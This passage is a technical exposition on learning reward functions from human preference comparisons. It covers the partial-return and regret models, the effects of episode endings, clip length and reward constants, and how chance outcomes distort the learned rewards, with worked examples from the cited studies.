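Most systems still assume that raters compare segments by summed reward, even if the raters judge some other way. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what such a system learns if people judge by regret. The system learns estimates of each action's advantage and treats them as rewards. If the estimates are perfect, the optimal policies stay the same for any discount factor, because the best action in every state has a reward of 0 and every other action has a negative reward. The agent therefore gives up nothing later by taking the best action now.

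The mistake can even speed up learning. In simulations on 100 small grid tasks with regret-based labels, a standard algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true rewards. The advantages already show which action is best, so the agent doesn't have to discover what each action leads to, as it does with the true rewards.

Assuming that raters judge by regret when they judge by sums of reward appears to be worse than the reverse mistake. On 100 simulated delivery maps, Knox and colleagues found that learning worked better with the partial-return model on regret-based answers than with the regret model on sum-based answers. This is a reason to assume sums when it is unclear how raters judge, although people's answers in the delivery task were closer to regret.

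The result depends on how accurate the estimates are. With limited labels, the highest learned reward in a state is not exactly 0, and these errors can make an agent too eager or too reluctant to end an episode. An agent can avoid this by skipping reinforcement learning and taking the action with the highest learned reward in each state. But that is safe only if the learned rewards are advantages. If raters judged by partial return, the learned rewards would be ordinary rewards, and the agent would choose actions without considering anything after the next step.

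## Segment length, episode endings and the constant that comparisons cannot see

Potential-based shaping can change the answers that the partial-return model predicts without changing the optimal policy. Adding the same number to every reward changes no predicted answer if the two clips in each pair are equally long, but it may change the optimal policy completely.

Suppose clip A has m steps, clip B has n steps, and a constant c raises the reward of every step. The partial returns rise by cm and cn, so the log-odds of preferring A become

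$$\big(R(A) + cm\big) - \big(R(B) + cn\big) = R(A) - R(B) + c(m - n)$$

When m = n, the last term is zero, so collecting more comparisons does not help determine the constant. Raters' mistakes can be used to estimate the size of the gap between two sums, but not a shift that changes both sums equally.

Every step in the corridor has the same reward, so any two equally long clips that stay inside the episode have equal sums. The model predicts an even split for all such pairs, whether the reward per step is −1 or +1. These comparisons therefore give no information about the sign of the reward, but the best policy depends on it. With −1, the straight walk from cell 3 has a return of −3 and the detour through cell 4 has a return of −5. With +1, the returns are 3 and 5, and an agent that paces for 101 steps before reaching the goal collects 101, so the best policy is never to reach it. This is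 still true with discounting. With γ = 0.99, staying away forever is worth 100 and the straight walk is worth 2.97.

The regret model does respond to the constant, because regret depends on which behaviour is best. Take two one-step clips that start in cell 1, one into the goal and one back to cell 2, with γ = 0.9. If the step reward is −1, the step back has a regret of 1.71 and the step into the goal has none, so the model predicts that 85% of answers favour the goal. If the step reward is +1, an agent that never finishes earns a discounted return of 10, while entering the goal earns only 1. Entering the goal then has a regret of 9, and the model predicts that only about one answer in 8,000 favours it.

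### Which tasks the constant can spoil

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step does not change the ranking of policies if every episode lasts exactly H steps, because it adds cH to every undiscounted return. The ranking also stays the same in a continuing task, which never ends, because the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to every discounted return, or 200 for c = 2 and γ = 0.99. The ranking can change when the agent's actions affect the length of the episode, because a positive constant then raises the return of longer episodes more, and a negative one lowers it more.

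The delivery task shows that the mistake can go in either direction. The van gets a reward of −1 on a plain road cell, and a coin on a road cell cancels that penalty. Coins do not disappear, so a van that moves back and forth between a coin cell and an adjacent plain road cell loses 1 every two steps. Adding a constant above 0.5 to the reward at each step turns that loss into a gain, which the van can collect forever instead of making the delivery.

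A negative constant can make the van end the episode sooner, even by hitting a sheep. Suppose the destination is 12 road steps away and a sheep is 2 steps away. Driving to the destination has a return of −11 + 50 = 39, and hitting the sheep has a return of −1 − 50 = −51. Adding −10 to the reward at every step changes these returns to −81 and −71, so the van heads for the sheep.

Knox and colleagues prove that the partial-return model is not identifiable in general in variable-horizon tasks, whether or not the labels contain errors. These tasks are common because a task that stops on success or failure usually has a variable horizon.

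### Removing the endings

The 2017 system avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes. In the standard versions of the robot tasks, an episode ends when certain measurements leave a set range, such as when the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues replaced this rule with a penalty for leaving the range, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or when a game was over. The game still restarted, but the agent's episode never ended. When a program supplied the labels, a penalty replaced the ending in every game except Pong, presumably because losing a point in Pong already lowers the player's score. The instructions for human raters had a similar effect, since they called a clip that shows the agent dying "definitely bad".

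Their stated reason was that endings carry information about the task even when the agent cannot see the reward. Suppose a hopping robot gets a reward of +1 for every step, whatever it does, in a task that ends when it falls. Its best policy is to stay upright as long as possible, even though nobody has answered any questions about how it should behave. An experiment meant to test learning from human answers alone would then attribute to those answers something the robot had learned from the environment.

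Knox and colleagues suggest that researchers may also have adopted the wider practice of giving all tasks a fixed length partly because the partial-return model does badly without it. They give no evidence about anyone's motives. The two explanations are related, because endings leak information through the level of the rewards, which equal-length comparisons do not determine. In the hopping example, the robot learns from the ending to stay upright only because the reward is positive. With −1 per step, it would learn to fall over at once. Christiano and colleagues gave the undetermined level as a reason for normalising the rewards, but they did not connect it with the removal of the endings.

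The change works because it turns the missing constant into something the comparisons can measure. Suppose every corridor episode lasts 10 steps and the agent waits in the goal cell once it gets there, with a reward of 0 per step. Starting from cell 4, the straight walk has a return of −4 and staying away has a return of −10. Adding 2 to every reward, including those for waiting, changes the returns to 16 and 10, so the gap is still 6. People can now compare clips of the agent waiting at the goal with clips of it walking. Under the true rewards, three steps of waiting beat three steps of walking in 95% of answers.

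The drawback is that someone has to run the task past its natural end, and raters have to judge what happens there. This is easy in a simulator but less natural for a robot that has finished cleaning a table, because raters then have to say how good it is to stand next to a clean table compared with wiping a dirty one.

Experimenters still avoid tasks with early endings. *SP3O* excluded simulated tasks in which episodes very often end early from its robot experiments, explaining that the experiments measured how performance changes with episode length. That reason is sensible, but it means the results don't cover the tasks in which the constant matters.

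### Normalised rewards and the wish to finish

A system that keeps the episode endings needs a value for the constant, and the usual processing of the rewards sets one implicitly. Shifting the rewards to a mean of zero makes an average step worth the same as a step after the episode has ended, which gives zero reward. An agent therefore gains by prolonging the episode if it expects above-average rewards from then on, and by ending it if it expects below-average ones.

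Suppose a reward model has learned the van's rewards perfectly, apart from the constant, and the system computes the mean reward over 100 recent steps, of which 79 were on plain road, 20 were on brick and one was a collision with a sheep. The rewards add up to −79 − 40 − 50 = −169, so the mean is −1.69. Subtracting it changes the reward for a road step from −1 to +0.69. With γ = 0.99, driving on the road forever is worth 69, while entering the destination on the next step is worth 51.69, so the van stays on the road.

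If the van had reached the destination on the last of those 100 steps, the mean would have been −0.69 and a road step would have had a reward of −0.31. The van would then hurry to the destination, as it should. People's preferences are the same in both cases, but the mean depends on how well the van was driving when the system computed it, and that keeps changing as the van learns. Dividing by the standard deviation afterwards doesn't help, because it changes the size of the rewards but not their signs.

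Other ways of processing the rewards set the constant differently. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) learned rewards from a handful of ranked demonstrations, most of them poor. Their method, T-REX, applies the partial-return formula to clips cut from these demonstrations. On Atari, they passed each learned reward through a logistic function before giving it to the agent, to control its scale. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so every step earns a positive reward, which favours staying alive in any game that can end.

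That is a good guess for most Atari games, and T-REX beat its best demonstration on seven of the eight games tested. It is a bad guess for Pong, where the learned reward came to favour long games that neither side clearly won. The agent lost by 2 points on average, while the best demonstration lost by 6. Brown and colleagues attribute the learned preference for long games to overfitting to the demonstrations. That is plausible, because a Pong game ends when one player has 21 points, so a loser who scores more points also lasts longer. But an all-positive reward also pushes the agent toward long games, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

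### Clips that run past the end

Knox and colleagues wanted to keep tasks that end, so as a stopgap they include segments in which the episode finishes early. The agent then stays in the final state and receives a reward of 0 for the remaining steps. The segment still has the full number of steps, but a constant added to the reward applies only to those before the episode ends.

In the delivery task, suppose the van reaches the destination on the first step of one three-step clip and on the third step of another. The sums are 50 and −1 − 1 + 50 = 48, so the model predicts that 88% of answers favour the early arrival. If every step's reward were higher by 2, the sums would be 52 and 54, and the prediction would fall to 12%. Answers to comparisons like this one can therefore be used to measure the constant added to each step's reward directly.

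Without the 375 human preferences that the researchers added to help it, the partial-return model drove worse than a random policy in the delivery task, while the regret model always produced near-optimal policies from the same answers. Knox and colleagues describe the partial-return model's performance in episodic grid worlds without the stopgap as catastrophically poor, with both human and computed answers.

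When a program answers exactly as the partial-return model assumes, a failure can't be due to people judging in some other way. Knox and colleagues tested the partial-return and regret models like this on 100 randomly generated delivery maps, training each model on answers it had generated itself. The clips began in random cells and followed three random actions. The regret model reached near-optimal driving on more maps at every training-set size, with and without errors in the answers, and the difference in average return was statistically significant in 86% of the comparisons. The partial-return model was therefore at a disadvantage even when it described the rater perfectly, though the constant need not be the only reason.

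The stopgap also depends on how raters judge. A rater who judges by regret would call two flawless drives equal even if one started closer to the destination. If the reward model gives every road step the same reward, that reward must be 0 to fit this judgment, and a van with that reward has no reason to hurry. For the system to learn that delay is bad, it needs either raters who count each step against a drive or a reward model that can give a lower reward to steps in the wrong direction.

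### Clips of unequal length

Comparing clips of different lengths seems like a way to measure the constant, since the log-odds then contain c(m − n). In the corridor, a two-step walk sums to −2 and a three-step walk to −3, so the model predicts that 73% of answers favour the shorter clip. With a step reward of +1, it would predict that 73% favour the longer one.

People may prefer long or short clips for reasons unrelated to the reward per step. A viewer who wants the agent to reach the goal could easily prefer the three-step walk because it gets further. If three out of four answers favour it, the log-odds are about 1.1, and the fitted reward is +1.1 per step. An agent trained on that reward stays away from the goal, although every rater wanted it to get there.

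A wrong constant also distorts the model's other predictions. If every fitted reward is too high by 0.1, and a 25-step clip and a 50-step clip would otherwise have equal returns, the model predicts that 92% of answers favour the longer clip. The same error would not affect predictions for clips of equal length.

It also matters whether people add rewards up or average them. With equally long clips, the sum and the average differ only by a fixed factor, which the scale of the rewards can absorb, so the data fit both equally well. With unequal clips, the sum and the average can rank the clips differently, and comparisons by someone who averages give no information about the constant, because adding c to every reward raises both averages by c. Researchers who want to use unequal clips would first have to find out which their raters do.

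Knox et al. and Christiano et al. both compared segments of equal length. In *SP3O*, the same difficulty arises after the segment ends, because a segment's score includes an estimate of the rewards the agent will collect afterwards. If one segment stops 300 steps before the end of the episode and the other stops 50 steps before it, the first leaves more time to collect rewards. The program that supplied the labels therefore counted only the next 50 steps for both.

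Ratings of single segments can also reveal the constant. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, studied a setting in which a rater gives each segment a thumbs-up with a probability equal to the logistic function of its summed reward. Adding c to every reward changes the log-odds of a thumbs-up by c times the segment's length, so the constant doesn't cancel. Three corridor steps would get a thumbs-up 5% of the time with a step reward of −1 and 95% of the time with +1. In effect, the rater compares the segment with an empty one, which is the comparison that Skalse and colleagues needed for their proof that fragments determine every reward. This works only if the rater's threshold between good and bad is a summed reward of 0. A rater who gives a thumbs-up to anything better than usual has a different threshold, which again makes the inferred constant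 wrong.

### How long a clip should be

If one behaviour earns 0.1 more reward per step than another, the partial-return model predicts that 52% of answers will favour it in a one-step clip, 73% in a 10-step clip and 99.8% in a 60-step clip. The robot clips in the 2017 experiments all lasted 1.5 seconds but contained anything from 15 to 60 steps, because the number of steps per second depends on the simulator. As long as all clips for a task have the same length, the fit can compensate for extra steps by learning smaller rewards per step. But a model fitted on short clips will be overconfident about long ones if people's certainty grows more slowly than the summed difference in reward.

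*SP3O* corrects for episode length by hand. To compare whole trajectories, the simulated rater that supplied the labels multiplied the difference in total reward by 10/H, where H is the length of the episode, so a given difference in average reward produced the same probability in short and long episodes. Without a correction like this, the rater would have become nearly infallible just because the episodes were longer.

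Near-infallible raters are a problem for a learner that relies on their mistakes. Du and colleagues worked out how much. They divided each episode into equal segments with one thumbs-up or thumbs-down each, and asked how much reward an agent loses, compared with an optimal policy, while it learns from these verdicts. Their upper bound on the loss contains the factor

$$e^{L\, r_{\max}/2}$$

where L is the length of a segment and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. With $r_{\max}$ = 1, the factor is about 12 for 5-step segments, 148 for 10-step segments and 22,000 for 20-step segments. They also proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can escape growth at almost this rate.

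The cause is the flat part of the logistic curve. When a segment's sum is far from 0, the verdict is almost always the same, so a good action and a slightly better one look nearly identical. If the rater reports the sum itself, there is no flat part, and Du and colleagues found that segment length makes hardly any difference. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reaches the same two conclusions for tasks where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It also allows segments of unequal length, and there the bound on the loss is lowest when all segments are equally long. The paper leaves open whether this is due to the problem itself or to the method of proof.

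These results cover the worst case for verdicts on single clips. They should carry over to comparisons only in part, because a comparison depends on the gap between two sums, which stays small when the clips show similar behaviour. The results also assume that raters become more certain as the sum grows. If raters judge by the average instead, long clips no longer have this disadvantage.

Human viewers need context, which favors longer clips. Single steps did poorly when Christiano and colleagues tested them on the robots, but that test used 700 computed labels, so the result can't be due to people struggling with still images. A likelier reason is that an answer about a clip constrains the rewards of dozens of steps at once. People also need some time to understand a clip, however short it is. Beyond a certain length, viewing time grew roughly linearly with the length of the clip. The researchers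 aimed for the shortest length at which this was true, which gives the most answers per hour of viewing once the viewer understands the scene.

Brown and colleagues had a different reason to worry about length, because nobody judged their clips directly. Each clip inherited the rank of the demonstration it came from, so a weak stretch of a good game counted as better than a strong stretch of a bad one. T-REX used 50-step clips on the robot tasks and clips of 50 to 100 observations on Atari, with both clips in a pair the same length. On Atari, the clip from the better demonstration also had to start at least as late in the game as the other. This avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the opening of a good one and encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses.

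In the racing game Enduro, clips of this length were not enough for the agent to score any points. Training on 2,000 pairs of whole demonstrations, with some frames left out, raised the average score to 587, against 84 for the best demonstration. In the 2017 experiments, 25-step clips of the same game were enough because the human raters could see one car closing in on another and reward that. A label copied from the final ranking doesn't reflect this kind of judgement, so the clip has to be long enough to include whatever made one demonstration rank above the other.

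The analysis in *SP3O* gives a formula for the trade-off between relying on the rater's guess about what follows a clip and having fewer clips to compare. If that guess can be wrong by up to ν and raters watch N steps in total per round of training, then with probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good the policy is stays below

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{L}{N}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)^{1/2} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

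where L is the clip length. Longer clips raise the first term and lower the second. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 a return can be at most 100. The main experiment's longest episodes gave the simulated rater about 90,000 steps per round. With δ = 0.05, the bound is then 1.4 + 0.96ν for 5-step clips and 4.5 + 0.61ν for 50-step clips. The longer clips have the lower bound only if the rater's guess can be off by more than about 9 points out of 100. With a sixteenth of the viewing, that threshold rises to about 35.

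In the test on the simulated running robot, the best clip length rose with the amount of viewing. The test covered eight lengths from 5 to 40 steps and six amounts of viewing, from a sixteenth to twice the usual amount, with 4,000 runs for each. However, the simulated rater answered every comparison 50 times so that the system could estimate how strongly the rater preferred one clip. With 5-step clips and the usual amount of viewing, that comes to about 450,000 answers per round for 100 rounds. The test supports the formula but gives little evidence about the best length for a project with a thousand human answers.

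When raters do judge by summed reward, longer clips have another advantage. Raters don't count what happens after a clip ends, so a decision that plays out over 50 steps can look right in every 25-step clip and still be wrong, as the junction example showed. No single length satisfies all these demands. Clips of a second or two are a reasonable compromise for raters' time, but the experiments that led to this choice did not test whether such clips suit the partial-return model.

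### One-step clips and the discount factor

When each segment is a single step, comparisons reveal neither the constant nor the discount factor. The discount factor multiplies only the second and later rewards in a segment, so it has no effect on single steps.

Suppose an agent can take a coin worth 1 and end the episode, or walk four steps without reward and collect a prize worth 2 on the fifth. The prize is worth 2γ⁴ at the start, which is 1.31 if γ = 0.9 and 0.82 if γ = 0.8. The agent should walk in the first case and take the coin in the second. In both cases, a rater who compares single steps by their reward ranks the prize above the coin and the coin above an empty step, with the same error rates.

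Comparisons of two-step clips can in principle reveal the discount factor γ. If the only reward is a prize worth 2, a clip that opens with the prize has a discounted sum of 2, and one that closes with it has a discounted sum of 2γ. The log-odds of preferring the first clip are then 2 − 2γ, which is 0.2 if γ = 0.9 and 0.4 if γ = 0.8. People would prefer the first clip in about 55% or 60% of answers, respectively, and telling these rates apart takes several hundred answers to that one question.

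The regret model does not have this gap, because the regret of even a single step depends on discounted future rewards. For the choice between the coin and the first step of the walk, it predicts that 58% of answers favour walking if γ = 0.9 and 45% if γ = 0.8. Under the partial-return model, the discount factor has to come from a source other than the comparisons, and Knox and colleagues suggest supplying it along with the preference data.

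Chatbots, the best-known systems trained on human preferences, use segments of length one. This does no harm when a single response is the whole episode, because there are no later responses to discount and the constant adds the same amount to every one-step episode. If developers use the same scores to train a chatbot over whole conversations, the total depends on the constant and on how much later responses count. If the average score is above zero, a longer conversation can have a higher total than a short one that solved the user's problem.

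## Chance outcomes and lucky segments

Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and pays 1,000 once in a thousand draws. Each purchase loses 1 on average, so a sensible agent doesn't buy one. But a clip of someone buying a winning ticket has a partial return of 998, while a clip of someone walking past the shop has 0. The partial-return model therefore predicts that practically everyone prefers the first clip. The lottery example comes from Knox and colleagues.

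The prediction may well be right, since most people would rather win than not play. But using such answers to work out whether an agent should buy tickets can go wrong in four ways, and fixing one may not fix the others. First, error-free answers give only the order of the outcomes, which is not enough to weigh a risk. Second, the reward model may be unable to distinguish a winning ticket from a losing one. Third, people may judge the decision to buy the ticket rather than its result. Fourth, an agent that learns to win comparisons may not be learning to collect reward.

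### How large a prize justifies the risk

The chance-based proof of Theorem 3.2 uses a task with a single decision. The safe action gives a reward of 0, while the risky action wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability. All later rewards are 0. With a prize of 11, the risky action is worth (11 − 10)/2 = 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. With a prize of 9, it is worth −0.5, so the agent should take the safe action.

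Noiseless labels are the same whether the prize is 11 or 9, because people who judge by summed reward prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing with either prize. A learner trained on labels from the task with a prize of 11 can therefore fit every label with a prize of 9, and its agent then plays safe when it should gamble. Longer clips don't help, because the later steps add no reward.

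Economists call a scale like this an ordinal utility, meaning that the order of the numbers matters but the gaps between them do not. Choosing between gambles requires a cardinal utility, in which the gaps matter too. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to derive one from preferences between gambles. In this task, it is useful to ask whether a rater prefers the safe outcome or a coin toss between the prize and the loss, because the answer changes when the prize passes 10. But a clip shows only one result of the toss. Knox and colleagues point out that Skalse and colleagues changed the learning problem for this reason, so that a training example could compare two distributions over trajectories.

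If people make logistic errors, their answers do differ between the two tasks. They would choose the safe clip over the prize about once in 60,000 answers when the prize is 11 and about once in 8,100 when it is 9, but these errors are too rare to be of much use. If a tenth of all answers are random, the rates become 5.0015% and 5.011%, and telling them apart would take about 20 million answers.

The learner needs many answers even when the gaps between rewards are small. Suppose every reward is a tenth as large, so that the prize is 1.1 or 0.9 and the loss is 1. The learner has to find out whether people favour the prize over the safe outcome more reliably than they favour the safe outcome over the loss. With a prize of 1.1, people choose the worse clip in 25.0% of answers comparing the prize with the safe outcome, and in 26.9% of answers comparing the safe outcome with the loss. Separating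 these rates with reasonable confidence takes roughly 4,000 answers to each question, although a wrong choice about the gamble loses only 0.05 in reward per decision.

The regret model needs far fewer answers here. With a prize of 11, playing safe has a regret of 0.5 and gambling has a regret of 0, whether the gamble wins or loses, so the model predicts that 62% of answers favour a gambling clip over a safe one. With a prize of 9, it predicts 38%. A few dozen answers can tell the two prizes apart, and even with noiseless labels, the preferred clip switches from safe to gambling when the prize passes 10.

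Knox and colleagues also simulated chance outcomes on randomly generated 5-by-5 grids. Each grid had one safe cell worth 50 and one, two or seven risky cells, which paid a good or a bad amount with equal probability. Entering any of these cells ended the episode, and every other move cost 1. The researchers tried four pairs of amounts on ten grids each, with 3,000 comparisons of three-step clips per grid. Each preference model learned from answers it generated itself. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour on every grid, and the table shows on how many grids the partial-return model did the same.

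| Good result | Bad result | Average | Labels without errors | Labels with logistic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | −24.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | −1 | 49.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 | −50 | 475 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | −1,000 | −450 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The first two settings are easy. When the risky cells give a reward of 1 or −50, the safe cell's reward is higher than both, so knowing the order of the outcomes is enough to choose correctly. When the risky cells give 100 or −1, their average is almost the same as the safe cell's 50, so it hardly matters which kind of cell the agent enters.

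The partial-return model failed in three of the four tests in the other two settings, which require the learner to weigh a gain against a loss. With 1,000 against −50, logistic errors did not help, presumably because raters almost never make mistakes over gaps of 50 or more. That would not explain the last row, where the gaps are just as large but training on labels with errors succeeded on every grid. Knox and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the learner can tell from the labels only that one result is very good and the other very bad, the average of the two fitted rewards may depend on details such as when training stops, and could fall on either side of the right answer.

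### One score for good and bad luck

Even perfect knowledge of the error rates doesn't help a reward model whose only inputs are the state and the action, because the model has to give an action in a given state the same score whether it turns out well or badly.

Suppose an action has a reward of +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Its average reward is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so an agent should prefer a safe action with a reward of 0. Now show people one-step clips of the two actions. When the risky action has gone well, 73% of answers favour it, and when it has gone badly, practically none do. Overall, it wins

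$$0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0 \approx 0.66$$

of the comparisons. The log-odds of 0.66 are about 0.65, so the fitted score is 0.65 above that of the safe action. An agent trained on this score takes the risky action every time and loses 1.1 on average. More comparisons only make the learner surer of the wrong number.

This happens because a comparison can only be won or lost. A loss of 20 makes the action lose one comparison, and a loss of 2,000 would do the same. The logistic curve limits the influence of both rare large losses and rare large gains. If the learner is trained on clips of lottery tickets in their natural proportions, most of the tickets lose, and the fitted score for buying one is about −2. Raising the prize from 1,000 to 10,000 would make each ticket worth 8 on average, but the score would still be about −2, so the learner would reject the excellent lottery as well as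 the bad one.

The error depends on the scale of the rewards. If the risky action's rewards are cut to a tenth, to +0.1 and −2, the action wins 48.4% of comparisons with the safe action and gets a score of −0.06. The true average is −0.11, so the score has the right sign but is too close to zero. The logistic curve is nearly straight when reward gaps are small, so raters who are often unsure produce a better estimate of the average than raters who rarely make mistakes.

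Longer clips can also help if they contain more than one gamble, because good and bad luck partly cancel within the clip before the logistic curve is applied. Suppose the agent takes the original risky action on all 25 steps of one clip and the safe action on all 25 steps of another. The risky clip has the higher sum only if the agent loses at most once, which happens 27% of the time. The fitted score is then −0.04 per step, which is still far from −1.1 but again has the right sign.

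A reward model that also receives the next state can separate the two results if they lead to visibly different states. It can give +1 to one transition and −20 to the other, and the agent then averages them as it learns from experience. The model that Christiano and colleagues used took only observations and actions, but in a clip of several steps, such a model can still attach the reward to the next observation if the result of the gamble is visible there. This does not work if the gamble ends the episode or falls on the clip's last step. Neither method works if the state doesn't show the result, for example if raters can see in a video that a robot has scratched the table but the model receives only the robot's joint angles.

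Even a learner that sees the next state may not learn how large a loss is. A rater who makes logistic errors would choose the −20 step over the safe one about once in 485 million answers, so the labels show only that this result is very bad. Suppose the fitted reward stops at −8, perhaps because of the penalty on large weights. The model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9997, so a few thousand more labels would hardly change the fit. But the gamble's average fitted reward is 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1, so the agent still takes it.

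In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a more general problem they called hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is unavailable to the reward model. Differences between raters are one example. They proved that fitting Bradley–Terry scores with hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they beat the others.

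Luck that is not in the reward model's input fits their definition, and the reason for the result applies to it too. At the best fit, the slope of the loss is zero, so the model's predicted number of wins for each option equals the actual number. If people compare every pair of options equally often, the option with the most wins therefore gets the highest score. This holds whether the answers vary because the raters differ or because the outcomes do.

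Add a third action with a certain reward of 0.5 to the example. Each action's win rate against the other two, and the rank that follows, are:

| Action | Average reward | Win rate | Fitted rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −20 | −1.1 | 61% | 1 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 53% | 2 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 36% | 3 |

The worst action ranks highest. The result applies directly to one-step clips. A longer clip's score must equal the sum of its step rewards, so the model cannot set each clip's score freely, and the clips' ranking need not follow their win rates.

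### Whether people judge the choice or the result

So far, the raters have looked only at what happened. The regret model assumes that they judge whether the agent chose well, and in a task with chance this requires a different formula from the one for the corridor. Write Q(s, a) for the return expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Knox and colleagues start from the regret of a single step without chance, V(s) − (r + V(s′)), and add the part of the result that was due to luck:

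$$\big[V(s) - (r + V(s'))\big] + \big[(r + V(s')) - Q(s,a)\big] = V(s) - Q(s,a)$$

At each step, the reward that the agent happened to receive and the state it happened to reach cancel out, leaving the gap between the best expected return and the expected return of the chosen action. The regret of a segment is the sum of these gaps over its steps.

Buying the lottery ticket has an expected return of −1 and walking past has 0, so every purchase has a regret of 1. The regret model predicts that people will prefer a clip of a purchase to a clip of someone walking past 27% of the time, whether or not the ticket wins. It also predicts that when a winning ticket is compared with a losing one, each will be preferred half the time, which seems unlikely if people are simply asked which clip they prefer.

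If the score includes luck, it is the change in expected return, r + V(s′) − V(s), which is 998 for the winner and −2 for the loser. When outcomes depend on chance, this score has the same weakness as partial return. In the task with the prize and the loss of 10, noiseless answers based on this score rank the segments in the same order whether the prize is 9 or 11.

The 2022 delivery study cannot show which of the two scores describes people better, because every move in its task had only one possible result, which makes the scores equivalent. Its finding that regret predicted the answers better than partial return therefore supports both equally. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the result, and that training or the wording of the question can affect which they judge. Psychologists have long known that the two are hard to separate. In 1988, Jonathan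 Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate other people's decisions, including medical ones. The students gave higher ratings to decisions that had turned out well, even though they knew what information the decision-maker had.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* includes an experiment on a delivery grid with random outcomes. Four cells contained tunnels, and a van that entered one came out of another at random, with no extra penalty. Entering was a good choice when the van was far from its destination and had little to lose, but a bad choice when it was close.

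Suppose the van is in a cell with a value of 45, next to a tunnel with exits in cells worth 49, 40 and 37. Ignoring the penalty for the move, entering the tunnel is worth 42 on average, so it has a regret of 3 wherever the van comes out. If the van comes out in the cell worth 49, its expected return rises by 4. When this lucky van is compared with one that keeps driving along the best route, the regret model predicts that 95% of answers favour the van on the best route, while the change-in-expected-return model predicts that 98% favour the lucky van.

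Thirty people took part, ten for each of three questions. The first group answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" The second answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which the researchers meant to encourage judgement by regret. The third answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which they intended to draw attention to where the van ended up as well as to the rewards along the way.

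When participants were asked the neutral question, the rule of choosing the clip with the greater change in expected return predicted 67.8% of their answers, and the rule of choosing the clip with the lower regret predicted 65.9%. Each participant judged 50 pairs, for about 500 answers in total, so the difference is fewer than ten answers. The two rules also agree on every pair in which neither van enters a tunnel. Participants may therefore have been judging the choice, its outcome or some mixture of the two.

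The wording had little of the intended effect. When the question asked about decision-making, regret predicted 61.2% of the answers, a drop that was not statistically significant. When the researchers allowed for logistic errors, each question moved the answers slightly towards its intended model, but again not significantly. The only significant effect was unintended, as the question about where to start made the answers fit the regret model better.

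The effects on learning were also mixed. With the change-in-expected-return model, reward functions learned from the "start with" answers led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the neutral answers. Asking about decision-making helped the regret model only with larger training sets. Each group had ten people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Other wordings might also work better.

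Judging a choice also requires the rater to know the odds. The action in the earlier example gives a reward of +1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. A rater who has watched it ten times has a 35% chance of never having seen the loss, and could then honestly call it a good decision. The people in the tunnel experiment knew the rules of the game, including how the tunnels worked, but someone watching an unfamiliar robot has to guess how often a risky grip fails.

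Even if raters knew the odds, their judgements of decisions would leave out information that judgements of results contain. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* suggests collecting both. Judgements of results would show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and judgements of decisions would show that buying the ticket is a mistake. Collecting both seems more promising than looking for the one model that people naturally follow, since people probably judge both results and decisions. But it requires questions that reliably produce one kind of judgement or the other, which the wordings in the tunnel experiment did not.

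### Winning comparisons and collecting reward

Some methods use preferences without assuming that a reward function underlies them. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, work directly with a preference margin, such as the probability of preferring one outcome to another minus one half. They compare two policies by drawing one step at random from the behaviour of each and comparing the two steps. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a positive average margin against it. They prove that such a policy always exists under standard conditions on the task, that it need only depend on the current state, and that it can be computed in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

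When the margin between two steps is the difference in their rewards, this goal is the same as maximising average reward. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that a margin can take this form only if the margin of A over C equals the sum of the margins of A over B and B over C. Margins from logistic win probabilities don't satisfy this condition. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the margins of A over B and B over C are both 0.23, but the margin of A over C is 0.38, not 0.46.

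In a task with chance, the difference can change which policy is best. An agent that always gambles on the action with rewards of +1 or −20 wins 66% of comparisons against an agent that always plays safe, so its margin is positive. If these are the only two actions, always gambling is the optimal policy, even though it loses 1.1 per step on average. In the earlier example, the preference for gambling came from a reward model that had no access to the outcomes. Here there is no reward model to improve, because people do prefer the gambling policy more often.

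Chance can even produce preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose that people make no errors and that three actions have these rewards:

- A always has a reward of 3.
- B has a reward of 2 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4.
- C has a reward of 4 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4.

A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 64%, and C beats A in 60%. Every answer follows the partial-return assumption, but giving each action a single score cannot reproduce this cycle. B has the highest average reward, 3.2. The policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons takes A about 41% of the time and B and C about 29% each, and its average reward is 3.0.

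Colaço Carr and colleagues argue that circular preferences are a reason to work with margins, since rewards cannot express them. Their examples are a person who chooses whichever option is better on two out of three features, and a group whose members have different rankings. Those circles reflect what people want, and averaging them away would lose that information. In a circle produced by luck, however, everyone agrees on how good each result is, and B is the right choice if the aim is to collect reward over many attempts.

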